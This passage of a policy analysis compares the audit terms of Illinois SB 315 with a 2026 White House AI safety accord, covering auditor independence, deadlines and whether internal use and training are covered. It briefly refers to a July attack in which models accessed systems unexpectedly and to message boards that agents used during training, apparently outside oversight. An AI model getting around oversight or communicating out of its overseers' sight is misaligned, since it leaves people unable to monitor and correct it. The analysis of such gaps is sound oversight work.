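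The auditor must be competent, have no financial interest in the developer, and charge a fee that does not depend on the result. The developer must provide all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

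These are strong terms for an audit of a company's procedures. The auditor doesn't have to certify that a model is safe, and might never run it. If a developer carefully follows a framework that meets the law's requirements, the auditor can report compliance even when the developer's agents have found a strategy that the framework doesn't address.

The White House accord has earlier deadlines but looser terms. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, describe it as a set of voluntary commitments, published on September 29, 2026. On December 3, the administration and the companies agreed on dates, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the accord nonbinding. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, gives the main ones:

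- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for internal controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls. The companies will also aim to have an independent committee of the board review compliance by then.

The auditor's job is to "monitor model safety", which mixes running a company's monitoring with assessing it. These tasks are better kept apart, because an auditor who helps to run the monitoring will find it awkward to report that it is poor. The published deadlines also don't specify what the auditor can see, who chooses the auditor, or whether the public will read the findings.

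The Illinois law clearly covers internal use. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) confirms that developers must assess catastrophic risks from using their own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The engrossed bill also requires them to send the state a summary of these assessments every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The accord's controls are meant to ensure that models do not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This wording would fit the July attack well and does not limit the controls to publicly available models, but it does not mention internal use.

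Neither text clearly covers what a model does during training. The Illinois definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing a model, but the bill requires developers to review their assessments when they decide to release a model or use it extensively themselves. That decision may come after months of training. Unless the developer's framework covered training runs or the auditor thought to ask, an auditor under the Illinois law might not learn of something like the message boards that OpenAI's agents used in training.
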